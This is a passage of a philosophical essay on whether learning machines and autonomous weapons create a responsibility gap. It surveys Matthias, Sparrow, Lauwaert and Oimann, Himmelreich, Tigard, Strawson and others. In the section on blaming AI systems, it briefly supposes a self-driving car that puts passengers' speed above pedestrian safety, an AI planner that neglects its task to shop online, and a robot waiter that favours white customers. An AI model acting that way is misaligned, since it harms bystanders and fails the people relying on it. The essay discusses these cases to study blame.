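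This is still a good reply to Matthias's broadest conclusion, which covers liability as well as blame. The case of the cat's owner shows that a traditional rule can make someone liable for unpredictable behaviour without any finding of fault. If Matthias's claim is only about blame, the case does not refute it, because the BGH did not say that the owner had done anything blameworthy.

Luciano Floridi uses the comparison to make a moral claim, according to Pellegrino and Garasic (2020) in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?* He likens artificial agents to children and higher animals, arguing that people can judge what such agents do as morally good or bad, while full moral responsibility belongs to the parents or owners. If that held for every harm, it would fill the gap in moral responsibility, but the legal precedents do not show that it does. Under German law, parents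 who supervised their child properly do not even have to pay for harm the child causes.

The rules that require fault are closer to moral responsibility. The owner of the snowy path was liable because the supervision had been inadequate, and one could reasonably blame an owner for that. But Matthias's puzzle is about people who took reasonable care and still could not have known what the machine would do. The German rules on employees and children excuse such people, while the rule on pets requires them to pay regardless of fault. The precedents give lawmakers several ways to compensate the injured child, but they do not show that a careful parent or manufacturer deserves blame for the injury. Whether liability without fault is itself a form of moral responsibility is a separate question.

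## Knowingly running a risk as a ground of responsibility

Marino and Tamburrini gave up on moral responsibility and offered liability instead. Other philosophers think this concedes too much. They argue that the makers and users of learning machines still meet the ordinary conditions for moral responsibility, because these people knowingly chose to run a risk. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter of a Cambridge handbook on AI, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) defend this view with an example about a driver.

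### The driver with epilepsy

Someone with epilepsy starts driving and has a seizure a few minutes later. During the seizure the driver cannot steer, brake or decide anything, and the car seriously injures a cyclist. If responsibility required control at the moment of the harm, the driver would have an excuse.

Lauwaert and Oimann think the driver is responsible all the same, because of the earlier decision to drive. The driver did not know that a seizure would come on this trip, but did know that one might come and that it could cause an accident. The driver was also able to weigh the wish to travel alone by car against this danger, and then got in on purpose. (One sentence of the chapter says that "few, if any, will hold you responsible" for the injury. This must be a slip, since the authors later call the driver responsible.)

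The example fits the three conditions that Lauwaert and Oimann consider jointly sufficient for moral responsibility: causing the harm, autonomy, and knowledge, which includes what the person should have known. They use "autonomy" to mean the ability to weigh options and decide, and the decision has to lead to the harm. Someone who decides to shoot a king is not responsible for his death if another assassin kills him first.

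Lauwaert and Oimann read Matthias and Sparrow as adding a further condition, that the person must still be able to influence events after setting them in motion. Lauwaert and Oimann agree that responsibility and control usually go together. A chief executive is responsible for poor results because other decisions would have produced better ones, and nobody is responsible for the weather. But they think the driver with epilepsy is responsible without having control.

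A defender of Matthias can answer that the driver had control when deciding to drive, since nobody forced them to. Philosophers call this "tracing", because it traces responsibility for an event back to an earlier act for which the person met the usual conditions. If this reading is right, the control condition still applies, but the person must meet it at the time of the earlier act. That is enough for Lauwaert and Oimann's purposes, because car owners and commanders also control whether they use their machines. Matthias himself reasons this way about the man with the candle, who cannot control how the fire spreads but knew the danger when he lit it.

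### The car owner and the commander

Lauwaert and Oimann apply the same reasoning to a self-driving car that hits a cyclist and an autonomous weapon that kills a civilian. They regard the user as the most obvious culprit in each case, either the car's occupant or the commander who decided to deploy the weapon, though designers and producers also contributed to the harm.

Neither the commander nor the car owner can predict whether an accident will happen, let alone when or where. But a car can have only so many kinds of accident, and hitting a cyclist is an obvious one. A user who never thought of it should have, because considering the possible harm is part of a user's role. Both users can also weigh the dangers against the benefits they expect, such as fewer deaths among friendly troops or time to work on the way to the office. If they then go ahead, they have deliberately accepted that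 the harm might occur, and others can justifiably blame or punish them when it does.

Lauwaert and Oimann use "responsible" in a fairly modest sense. They take a morally responsible person to be a rightful candidate for praise, blame, reward or punishment, who need not receive any of these. They say it is not certain that the driver with epilepsy would be punished.

Lauwaert and Oimann also accept that machines can reduce a person's responsibility. A soldier who shoots the wrong man with a working pistol bears most or all of the responsibility for his death. In a second case, a drone searches for a terror suspect and reports back to the soldier, who gives the order to fire. Because of a manufacturing defect, the drone has found the wrong person. Most people would consider this soldier less responsible, because the decision rested on false information. Lauwaert and Oimann think responsibility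 remains even when the machine does everything, because somebody still decides to hand the task over, knowing what may happen.

They challenge their opponents either to show that people are wrong to hold the driver with epilepsy responsible, or to find a morally important difference between that driver and the user of an autonomous machine. Sparrow would answer that a truly autonomous weapon chooses its targets, whereas a seizure does not choose anything.

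### Child soldiers

Child soldiers are a closer comparison, because they make choices too. Sparrow uses them to argue that there is a gap. In his view, young children cannot be responsible for killing because they do not understand the full moral significance of what they do, or how a punishment would relate to their crime. Yet they make enough of their own decisions that the officers who send them into battle do not control them.

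Sparrow stresses that the difficulty with using children is that they could decide to do something else, however reliable they are. A child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the difficulty would remain. When child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, he writes, no one was in control, and civilians died without anyone being responsible for their deaths. He admits that people usually try to avoid this conclusion by treating every agent as either a mere instrument or a fully responsible person, but he does not find this convincing for children.

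Lauwaert and Oimann draw the opposite conclusion from almost the same story. An officer gives a child a weapon to fight the enemy, and the child kills innocent civilians. People would very probably hold the officer responsible, but few would hold the child responsible. The officer knew that something terrible might follow and that nobody could then stop it. Lauwaert and Oimann ask why the same should not be true of people who decide to use autonomous weapons.

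Both sides accept that the officer does not control what the child does, but they differ on how the child's choice affects the officer's responsibility. Sparrow assumes that when an action originates in an agent and reflects the agent's own ends, nobody else can be responsible for it. Even a child's limited autonomy therefore weakens the connection between the officer and the killing. Lauwaert and Oimann assume that the officer's own decision can make the officer responsible, whatever the child decides later.

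Sparrow's assumption is hard to accept as a general rule. Lauwaert and Oimann also imagine a scientist who, on someone's orders, kills her colleagues by dropping a tube of poison. The person who gave the order is morally responsible, even though the scientist is a competent adult who chose to obey. If her choice does not excuse that person, it is hard to see why a child's choice would excuse an officer. Sparrow could reply that the officer never ordered the child to kill civilians. That difference is real, but it makes the officer's responsibility depend on what the officer knew and risked, as Lauwaert and Oimann argue.

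Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, explain what such an officer does wrong. They consider the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and have no doubt that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the children's killings. This case is easy because the group wanted unjust killings, so they add a milder one, in which an adult gives a child a gun to fight in a justified conflict. This is negligent for the same reason as letting a learner driver drive alone, which is that the child is not yet competent, and the adult is responsible for the outcome.

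Simpson and Müller do accept that children sometimes kill without anyone being fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say that nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. But unlike the officer who uses child soldiers, those parents had not armed their sons or sent them out to fight.

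The argument from negligence works because children are bad at the task. It would not obviously apply to a commander whose weapon was better than any human soldier at telling combatants from civilians. We need some other ground for finding that commander responsible.

### Control over the risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offered such an argument in 2019. He agrees with Sparrow that responsibility depends on capacities such as control, as Oimann and Tollon (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. Himmelreich and Sparrow disagree about whether the commander has enough control. Himmelreich argues that even a commander who does not control a particular harm controls the risk of harm.

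On his demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would reliably happen after a certain order and would not happen without that order. Suppose a commander tells an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander did not control that bombing, because in similar circumstances the same order might have led the weapon to bomb something else or nothing. But the commander did control whether there was a machine over the region that might bomb the wrong people, because there was such a risk with the order and none without it.

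Himmelreich compares this to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and uses a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. The killer cannot control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The killer wants somebody to die, though, while the commander may hope that no innocent person will. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and one of the rescuers die. The rescue commander wanted everyone to survive, but other people can still properly ask why he or she took the risk. Whether the rescue commander also deserves blame depends on details such as whether the decision was reckless.

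Himmelreich's argument therefore supports answerability better than blameworthiness. It also makes the commander answerable for taking a risk, not strictly for the bombing. This may disappoint the families of the dead soldiers, who want someone to answer for those deaths. In practice the difference could be small, since the families would ask the same officer much the same questions.

### Acceptable risks and bad luck

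The driver with epilepsy seems culpable partly because we imagine a serious risk that the driver could easily have avoided. If the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and had a doctor's permission to drive, most people would call the driver unlucky to have one at the wheel. The careful owner of a well-tested self-driving car seems to be in the same position. Every motorist knows that cars sometimes kill cyclists, so if knowingly running that risk were enough for blame, every careful driver in a fatal accident would be to blame.

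Simpson and Müller's account of engineering shows how strong this objection is. They use "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be, given its value, its cost and who bears the risk. If a bridge collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a posted limit of five tons, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, and the money needed to make the bridge withstand such rain was better spent elsewhere, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

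Simpson and Müller conclude that an autonomous weapon could likewise kill some civilians without anyone being blameworthy, which they call a blameworthiness gap. If a weapon need not be perfectly reliable to be morally permissible, one that attacks, say, one civilian for every hundred combatants might be permissible. So although they criticize Sparrow, they accept a gap themselves, but they do not think it makes the weapons wrong to use.

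Such a weapon would have to expose civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk would have to be as low as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show that reducing total deaths is not enough. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means about 40 deaths. One policy would reduce the expected deaths to 11, but would raise the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. Those people could reasonably object. Simpson and Müller compare this with a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for everyone else. About ten people would still die, but nobody's risk would have increased. They think weapons that met both of their conditions would be fair in the same way. For self-driving cars, a similar test would be whether cyclists are safer with the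 cars on the road than without them.

This gives Lauwaert and Oimann a good reply to the objection about luck. If it was unfair to impose the risk, the people who knowingly imposed it did wrong and are to blame for the harm. If it was fair, and everyone took proper care, nobody did wrong, so the lack of anyone to blame is no more a responsibility gap than it is after a flood.

The people involved may still have to answer for the harm, however. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not blameworthy, but it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand an explanation and an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. On Kiener's account, the driver is answerable because he caused a kind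 of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. Kiener thinks many people could be answerable in this way if an AI system drives the lorry.

Kiener notes that the philosopher David Shoemaker would not consider the lorry driver even answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. But someone who knowingly uses a risky machine has judged that the benefits are worth the risk, and can reasonably be asked to defend that judgment. Lauwaert and Oimann's claim that people are responsible for the risks they take is therefore convincing if it means that people must answer for those risks. It is too strong if it means that they are to blame, unless it excludes risks that were fair to impose.

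### Choosing to accept the machines

Whether a risk is fair depends largely on decisions that other people make long before a user switches the machine on. Simpson and Müller say that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and build autonomous weapons, and are blameworthy if they fail to do so and the weapons then kill people through faults that the required standards would have ruled out. Johnson claims more broadly that whether a responsibility gap ever arises depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is.

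Johnson thinks Matthias and Sparrow treat technological development as a series of steps that leads inevitably to machines beyond anyone's control. Research on the history and sociology of technology suggests otherwise. Funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all influence which machines engineers develop and which ones people use. As evidence that robots need not become ever more independent, she cites a 2012 US Department of Defense publication that suggested putting less emphasis on robot autonomy and more on robots that support human decisions.

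Johnson argues that a gap would arise only if people created, released and accepted machines that nobody can understand or control, and also accepted that no human is responsible for what those machines do. Her main point is that people can accept such machines without accepting that nobody is responsible for them. A city could, for example, allow cars on its streets that nobody fully understands and still require the manufacturer to account for every crash. She worries that talk of an inevitable gap will make people comfortable with having nobody responsible, and distract them from designing machines for which someone is.

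*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes a similar argument about armies. It treats AI as the latest of many weapons, including long-range artillery and strategic bombers, that have put more distance between attackers and their victims. On this view, any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice.

Johnson accepts that a gap could arise, since people might one day accept robots for which no human is responsible. Matthias could also object that deciding to hold manufacturers responsible does not make it just to do so. Her argument works better against his claim that society cannot realistically give up learning machines. It also strengthens the case for holding makers responsible, because engineers who could have built a more predictable machine, and chose not to, cannot treat its unpredictability as beyond their control.

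### The robot pet as a risk

Matthias's galloping robot is a harder case than the self-driving car, because people do not usually think of a toy as dangerous. Suppose again that it injures a neighbour's son. The robot's owners chose to switch it on, and they knew it was still learning new ways to walk. A moving object hitting a small child is a familiar kind of accident, even if galloping is an unusual cause. But people can reasonably expect a toy sold for children not to injure one. If the owners had seen nothing worrying, they took a small, ordinary risk, and they would owe the boy's family an explanation but would not deserve blame. It would be different if they had watched the robot gallop past him that morning and then left the two alone together.

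The manufacturer is more like the driver with epilepsy. It chose to sell a robot that would keep changing how it walked in homes with children, knowing it would try movements no engineer had tested. On Himmelreich's account, the manufacturer controlled whether there was a risk of such accidents, even though it did not control what this robot did that afternoon. If it could have limited the robot's speed cheaply and did not bother, it exposed children to an unnecessary risk and is to blame for the injury. If it did limit the speed and tested the robot thoroughly around children, and the boy simply fell at an unlucky angle, it may have to explain the accident without being to blame for it.

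Matthias would reply that the manufacturer could not have known about the galloping. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that there may be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable, so their answer depends on whether it is enough to foresee that the robot might run into someone.

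## The claim that practices of holding responsible adapt to new kinds of agent

Matthias disagrees with Lauwaert and Oimann about the conditions for responsibility, but they all ask first whether a person meets those conditions and only then whether others may blame that person. Some philosophers instead start from how people hold one another responsible, and think that someone is responsible if it is fitting to respond to them in those ways. On this response-dependent view, no prior fact about a person's capacities settles the question. People already respond differently to adults, toddlers, psychopaths and dogs, so they may find suitable responses to learning machines too.

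### Resentment and the objective attitude

This view starts from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do. Strawson describes a dispute between pessimists, who think that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true, and optimists, who think blame would still be justified because it regulates behaviour in socially desirable ways. He thought the optimists had left out something vital, and to find it he turned from punishment to what people feel when others treat them well or badly.

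If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they slipped while trying to help you or did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you will not resent the slip. Resentment is therefore a response to the attitude behind an injury. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason 2013) defines all reactive attitudes as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show one another. Strawson says these attitudes rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill. People demand it for themselves when they feel resentment, for others when they feel indignation, and of themselves when they feel guilt. He thinks the three belong together, and that anyone who had only one or two of them would be "a moral idiot or a saint".

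Strawson then asks what makes people give up their resentment, and sorts the usual pleas into two groups. Pleas in the first group, such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", suggest that the injury showed no ill will, but the agent is still someone others could properly resent on another occasion. Pleas in the second, such as "He wasn't himself" and "He's only a child", give people reason to see the agent differently. Philosophers now usually call the first kind excuses and the second kind exemptions.

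People tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards a small child or a severely deranged adult. They see such a person as someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". The attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. "Though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him," Strawson writes. He holds that people adopt this attitude towards the child because the child cannot yet take part in ordinary adult relationships, not because they think the child's behaviour is determined.

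The objective attitude is partly a matter of choice. A person can take it toward a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy, or to escape the strain of involvement. But Strawson thinks nobody could live like that all the time. He sees the commitment to ordinary relationships, and to the resentment and gratitude that come with them, as part of the framework of human life. People can question a particular case of resentment within that framework, but he thinks no theory could persuade them to give up the framework itself.

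Strawson's lecture does not by itself show that learning machines leave no responsibility gap. When a robot pet hurts a child, the manufacturer can say "We didn't know", which is an excuse, and everyone can add "It's only a machine", which sounds like an exemption. That leaves no one to resent. A defender of Strawson could reply that nothing is missing, because resentment is a response to ill will or disregard, and nobody showed any. This is a good answer about resentment, but the child's family may want something other than a person to resent. Strawson also admits that he deals in "crude dichotomies".

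### Three kinds of responsibility

Gary Watson and David Shoemaker replaced Strawson's sharp division with a finer one. Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility, attributability and accountability, and Shoemaker later added a third, answerability. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses their character or what they care about. They are answerable for it if it reflects their judgment about what there was reason to do, so it makes sense to ask them why they did it. They are accountable if others can properly demand better treatment from them and resent them when they fall short.

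The party guest who sweeps a vase off the table out of spite is responsible in all three ways. The act shows a spiteful character, and other guests may think less of the guest for it. The host can ask why the guest did it. The host can also be angry, because the guest knew the vase mattered to its owner and smashed it for that reason.

Someone can be responsible in some of these three ways but not others. Imagine that the guest is a psychopath who enjoys the host's distress. The act is cruel, and the guest may be quite able to explain why he did it. But if he cannot see another person's distress as a reason to stop, it is doubtful whether the host should resent him, since to resent him is to demand that he recognise that reason. He would then be responsible in the first two ways but not the third. A toddler who throws the vase has hardly any settled character for the act to express, and can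 say little about why it seemed a good idea.

These distinctions allow for agents who meet only some of the conditions for responsibility. On Shoemaker's account, an agent can be an appropriate target of one kind of response but not another, whereas Strawson's exemptions can make it look as if a person is either a full member of the moral community or someone to be managed.

### Tigard on toddlers, companies and machines

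The philosopher Daniel Tigard used this work in two papers to deny that machines create a responsibility gap. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard 2021) argues that people could hold artificial systems responsible in some ways. The paper he refers to as its follow-up, which deals with the alleged gap, came out a year earlier.

*Artificial Moral Responsibility* begins from a dilemma. If machines that make morally important decisions are inevitable, as Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach believe, it seems people must either hold back from using them or rapidly and drastically change their moral and legal norms. Tigard thinks existing theories of responsibility offer a way out. He asks which of the many ways people hold others responsible could extend to a machine, rather than stretching the notion of an agent to include machines. He describes his view as consistent with Johnson's claim that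 any gap depends on human choices, though Johnson meant choices about how to design technology and he means choices about where to direct praise, blame and correction.

Some of these practices do not require a target that feels anything. Courts fine companies even though a company is unlikely to feel remorse, which suggests Sparrow was too quick to rule out sanctions for anything that cannot suffer. A machine that learns could change its behaviour when people correct it, and Tigard cites research on devices that recognise human emotions and so might register displeasure. He accepts that sanctions would probably work less well on a system more intelligent than people. People can also take on blame themselves. Tigard thinks doctors should often do this after a medical error, and even after some harms they could not have avoided.

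In the follow-up, *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects both the pessimists, who want to scale back AI or stop its development, and the optimists, who want to bridge the gap. Both assume there is a gap, and he thinks they are wrong because responsibility is "a dynamic and flexible process" that can include new technology. As Oimann and Tollon explain, he uses the difference between answerability and accountability to show that no single gap exists. People deal with an immense range of individuals and adjust their responses to each. If a machine is a poor target for one response, it may still be a suitable target for another, or some human may be a suitable target instead.

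The argument has some force against anyone who treats responsibility as a single thing that is either present or absent. If a toddler breaks a vase despite having attentive parents, hardly anyone sees a crisis of responsibility. The parents scold the child a little, apologise to the host and move the other vases. Tigard can fairly ask why harm caused by a robot should be more troubling.

But even if there is no single responsibility gap, there may still be a gap of some kind. Suppose engineers can correct a robot and the company can explain what went wrong, but nobody deserves resentment. There may still be a gap in accountability if somebody ought to be accountable for the harm. Splitting responsibility into kinds could even leave more gaps, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count four.

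Tigard's concessions make his conclusion milder than his title. He writes that his mechanisms for holding "diverse objects" responsible will differ from the robust kinds of responsibility people ascribe to one another. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, a reply to a critic, Tigard (2021) says that AI is too different in kind from human beings to be a candidate for the same sorts of responsibility. He still thinks responsibility lies mainly in a community's attitudes and practices, and that such communities now contain artificial agents. Matthias could agree with most of this, because he was worried about the robust kinds of responsibility.

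Children and animals can also support the opposite conclusion. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, opens with children and dogs at a playground and a park. They are agents of some sort, but only moral agents are open to reactive attitudes, and computers and cars are not moral agents. On this description, scolding a toddler is training, and it resembles holding someone responsible because parents use the same words and tone of voice for both.

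Mark Coeckelbergh reaches a similar position to Tigard's by asking to whom people are responsible. On his relational account, as Oimann and Tollon describe it, a person who uses a machine is responsible to the people it affects. He keeps control and knowledge as conditions of responsibility but interprets them from the user's point of view, so they depend on how the situation, the surroundings and other people appear to the user. For instance, someone riding in a self-driving car may gradually stop noticing cyclists, and an account of responsibility for accidents should consider that change. In a later article he connects this idea to the demand that AI be explainable. A doctor who follows a program's advice would owe the patient an explanation, and so would have a reason not to use a program whose advice they cannot explain. This account is a useful guide to what users owe other people before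 an accident, but it is less clear how it would settle who is to blame after one that no explanation could have prevented.

### Why the two sides talk past each other

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because its participants disagree, mostly without saying so, about whether being responsible or holding responsible comes first. On the first view, whether someone is responsible depends on things such as control and knowledge, and resentment and blame are at best good evidence of it. On the second, responsibility consists in these responses. Many philosophers attribute the second view to Strawson, though Oimann and Tollon note that he never used the phrase "holding responsible" or said that he was reversing the usual order.

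They sort seven authors into two camps by the language of their best-known papers. The "being" camp bases responsibility on capacities such as autonomy or control, and the "holding" camp bases it on changing practices.

| | There is a gap | There is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible comes first | Sparrow, Roff | Danaher, Kraaijeveld, Himmelreich |
| Holding responsible comes first | Nobody found | Tigard, Coeckelbergh |

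Heather Roff, like Sparrow, writes about autonomous weapons. She argues that the weapons lack moral autonomy and that the people behind them lack control. Danaher argued in 2016 that people are innate retributivists, and that if they want to punish someone for what a robot did and can find no appropriate target, there is a "retribution gap". Steven Kraaijeveld replied that such urges are a poor guide to who deserves blame, so their frustration does not matter much. Although Danaher starts from psychology, he defines moral responsibility by whether an agent has the right capacities and used them at the time, rather than by whether people hold the agent responsible.

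The classification explains why some of the replies seem to miss their target. Suppose Sparrow and Tigard are discussing a weapon that has bombed surrendering soldiers. Tigard says that the army can demand an explanation from the commander, correct the weapon and change its rules. Sparrow objects that none of this shows that the commander controlled the bombing. Tigard replies that people hold one another responsible in many ways that do not depend on control. Sparrow and Himmelreich could have a more productive argument, since they agree that control matters and disagree only about whether the commander had it.

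The table's sorting is rough. Seven authors are a small sample, and a writer can use the word "control" without having a theory of what makes people responsible. Danaher also fits badly in the "no gap" column, since his later article defends the "virtue" of responsibility gaps. Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility depend partly on capacities, such as the ability to judge reasons. Tigard can use them in a response-dependent theory, but a philosopher who rejects such a theory could use the same distinctions.

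The position in the table's empty box seems coherent, though Oimann and Tollon think it very unlikely that anyone would hold it. People who see responsibility as a practice tend to see the practice as adaptable, they argue, so a problem with machines looks like something for the practice to sort out. But a practice might adapt slowly or not at all, leaving the families of people killed by a new kind of machine with good reason to demand an answer and no established way of demanding it from anyone. Or the practice might contain both a strong expectation that somebody answer for such deaths and excuses that let everybody off. To rule this out, Tigard would have to show that responsibility practices do adapt in the right way, because their flexibility shows only that they can.

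Oimann and Tollon suggest that the two camps could find common ground in the work of Michael McKenna, who treats responsibility as something like a conversation and thinks that being responsible and holding someone responsible depend on each other. They also complain that the debate has dealt almost entirely with weapons and vehicles and has rarely considered what a particular system can do.

### When people blame the wrong target

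If responsibility depends on how people respond, it may seem that people can never be wrong about who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon imagine that most people start to hold very young children morally responsible. It would be absurd to conclude that the children had become responsible. Philosophers who treat being responsible as more basic than holding responsible can easily explain the mistake by saying that small children lack the necessary capacities, but those who treat holding responsible as more basic cannot start from that explanation.

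Practices of holding people responsible can also wrongly exclude some people. Strawson's list of people whom others do not resent includes "a hopeless schizophrenic", a description few would now accept as a reason to treat someone as outside ordinary relationships. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) criticises the idea that capacities should decide who is exempt. If the practice of 1962 wrongly excluded some people, that is another reason not to treat practice as the final authority.

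The usual reply is that a response counts only if it is fitting. Oimann and Tollon describe someone who sees a long brown thing in the water, takes it for a snake and is frightened. The fear is rational, given what the person can see, but it does not fit, because the thing is a piece of wood. It would still not fit if a thousand people on the bank were frightened too. Similarly, resentment treats its target as having shown ill will or disregard towards someone. A two-year-old who breaks a vase has not shown such disregard, so resentment does not fit the child, however many people feel it.

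The reply answers the objection that the response-dependent view makes responsibility depend on whom people happen to resent. But it also makes the child's abilities part of the explanation again, since a two-year-old cannot show disregard partly because they do not understand what other people may demand. A defender of the view can answer that these abilities matter only because of what resentment is, and that there is no independent list of requirements against which to check it. R. Jay Wallace finds it "incredible" that there should be prior facts about responsibility to which such emotions must conform.

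The two sides now agree about the toddler and will probably agree about the robot, whichever of them is right. If resentment fits only those who can understand a demand for goodwill, it does not fit a robot pet, even if everyone resents it. Nor does a habit of blaming manufacturers make resentment fit a manufacturer who took every reasonable care. To close the gap, Tigard therefore has to show that people's new responses to machines would be fitting, not just that people may come to have them.

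Experiments suggest that people are already inclined to blame robots. Oimann and Tollon think this poses the greatest difficulty for authors like Tigard. If reactive attitudes constitute responsibility, and people have them towards robots, then these authors must either accept that robots are sometimes to blame or explain why these attitudes do not make robots responsible.

### Blaming a machine that cannot take it to heart

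Most people would say that blaming a robot is pointless because it feels no guilt or regret for what it did. This matters a good deal on Strawson's account, because resentment, indignation and guilt have common roots and it is hard to imagine one of them without the others. A machine that people could resent but that could never feel guilt would be a very odd member of the moral community.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that blaming a machine can make sense. Their main argument is only for this claim, not that the machine is blameworthy. If blaming something would do enough of the good that blaming people does, they say, there is some reason to blame it, though other reasons may outweigh this one. They restrict the argument to systems that have something like beliefs and goals and act on them, which they think many existing AI systems do.

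One traditional purpose of blame, giving the guilty what they deserve, does not carry over to machines, because blame does not seem to hurt them. Altehenger and Menges also doubt that hurting the guilty is good in itself. Changing behaviour is a more promising purpose. A machine could learn from being blamed, or pass the complaints to a human supervisor who would reprogram it. It might respond better than people do, since it would not suffer from weakness of will or blame its accusers in return.

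More surprisingly, they claim that blame can be worthwhile even when the machine does not register it. They imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. Pedestrians who angrily condemn the car are standing up for themselves and showing other people which standards they hold. They may also start a discussion about how such cars should drive. People condemn American slaveholders and German Nazis for similar reasons, although the wrongdoers are dead.

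Altehenger and Menges add a purpose that they take from T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that blaming someone means recognising that they have damaged a relationship and changing one's attitude to them accordingly. An employer whose butler draws up careless staff plans may give the task to someone else. If an AI system draws up the plans but starts neglecting them to search for bargains online, its users can likewise stop relying on it. Some people also have relationships with pets or care robots, and may want to spend less time with one that has hurt them.

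This last purpose stretches the meaning of "blame". Someone whose lawnmower keeps stalling will also stop relying on it, and nobody would call that blame. Altehenger and Menges could reply that a lawnmower has no priorities, whereas the AI system has the wrong ones. But a dog has priorities too, and its owner's response to them looks very much like the managing and training that Strawson contrasted with resentment.

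The comparison with slaveholders has a different weakness. Slaveholders were moral agents when they committed their crimes, so they deserved the condemnation even if it came too late for them to hear it, whereas the car may never have been a moral agent. The pedestrians could protest just as loudly against the company that set the car's priorities or failed to check them, and the company could act on the protest.

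Altehenger and Menges take seriously the worry that blaming machines would let designers and companies escape blame. They reply that this worry can outweigh the reason to blame the machine, but that in some cases no person will be blameworthy. They also think that people sometimes need to respond immediately. If a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else, another diner may want to condemn the robot to show solidarity with those kept waiting, and the people who built it are not there.

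Altehenger and Menges also answer the complaint that it is wrong to blame something that is not blameworthy. They argue that this is usually unfair to people because blame hurts, so if blame does not hurt a machine, blaming it does no harm and is not unfair to it. Sparrow had used the same fact, that machines do not suffer, to argue that nobody could punish them.

But this argument cannot support the reply from fittingness. Blame does not become fitting because it sends a useful signal, just as fear of the floating stick did not become fitting if it kept children away from the water. Altehenger and Menges accept this in the case of children, saying that blaming a child may be permissible because it has good effects, without being fully appropriate. Strawson's pessimist similarly complains that the usefulness of blame in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort" of basis for it. McGeer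 (2014) reads Strawson himself as a consequentialist, which would bring him closer to Altehenger and Menges, but even on that reading one would have to distinguish the value of having a practice of blame from the value of blaming a particular target. Altehenger and Menges's argument gives people a reason to shout at the car, but it does not show that the car is responsible, so it does not fill the gap that worried Matthias.

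### How people might respond to the robot pet

Tigard cites a 2016 news report in which a mother said that a security robot at a shopping centre had injured her 16-month-old son. Matthias imagines a similar case, in which a robot runs into the neighbour's small son. The boy's parents are likely to feel several things at once, and on the response-dependent view, the question is which of those feelings are fitting and towards whom.

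The boy's parents may shout at the robot. Shouting might relieve their feelings or show their son that they are on his side, and a more advanced robot might learn from it. But this robot galloped because galloping saved its battery, and it had no idea that the boy mattered. Resenting it is no more fitting than resenting a puppy that knocks a child over. The fitting response is the objective attitude, which here means switching the robot off and having someone retrain it.

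Attributability is the kind of responsibility that comes closest to applying to the robot. The gallop was the robot's own in a thin sense, since it arose from the robot's learning and served a goal the robot was pursuing. People might call the robot reckless, as they might call a horse bad-tempered. But the robot is not answerable, because it did not judge whether saving its battery was worth the danger to the boy. The manufacturer made roughly that kind of judgment when it decided to sell the robot, so the boy's parents can demand an explanation from the company.

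Whether anyone is accountable depends on how much regard the people involved showed for the boy. His parents can fittingly resent owners who ignored a warning, or a company that skimped on testing. If everyone was careful, the parents' resentment has no proper target, however flexible human practices are. Tigard would say that the explanation, the retraining and perhaps the company's willingness to take the blame are enough. Someone who thinks there must still be a culprit would have to explain why this injury requires one more than an injury from a puppy does.

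## Whether liability without fault is moral responsibility

A dog owner who took every care may still have to pay for a bite, but having to pay does not make the owner to blame for it. The rules for animals, children and employees may therefore show only who must pay for a harm, while Matthias and Sparrow also wanted to know who is to blame.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) objects that strict liability for robots, which Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini suggest, does not settle questions of moral responsibility. Goetze sees the appeal of comparing robots with livestock, since cows wander around a pasture without human direction and may damage a neighbour's land, much as a drone moves through its patrol zone and may attack the wrong target. Making the farmer pay may be good policy, but it does not establish whether the neighbour should resent the farmer. Strict liability also has no counterpart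 for praise, so it cannot establish whether engineers deserve credit when their machine does good. And since laws differ between countries and can be unjust, Goetze thinks it would be a mistake to settle moral questions by appeal to them.

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that if there were no one to compensate the victims of robots, lawmakers could fix that fairly easily with strict liability, vicarious liability or a social insurance fund. He thinks a lack of anyone to punish would be much harder to fix, because punishment is supposed to go to people who deserve it.

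The objection is right about blame, but blame is only one part of moral responsibility. A careful owner might still owe the victim something besides money.

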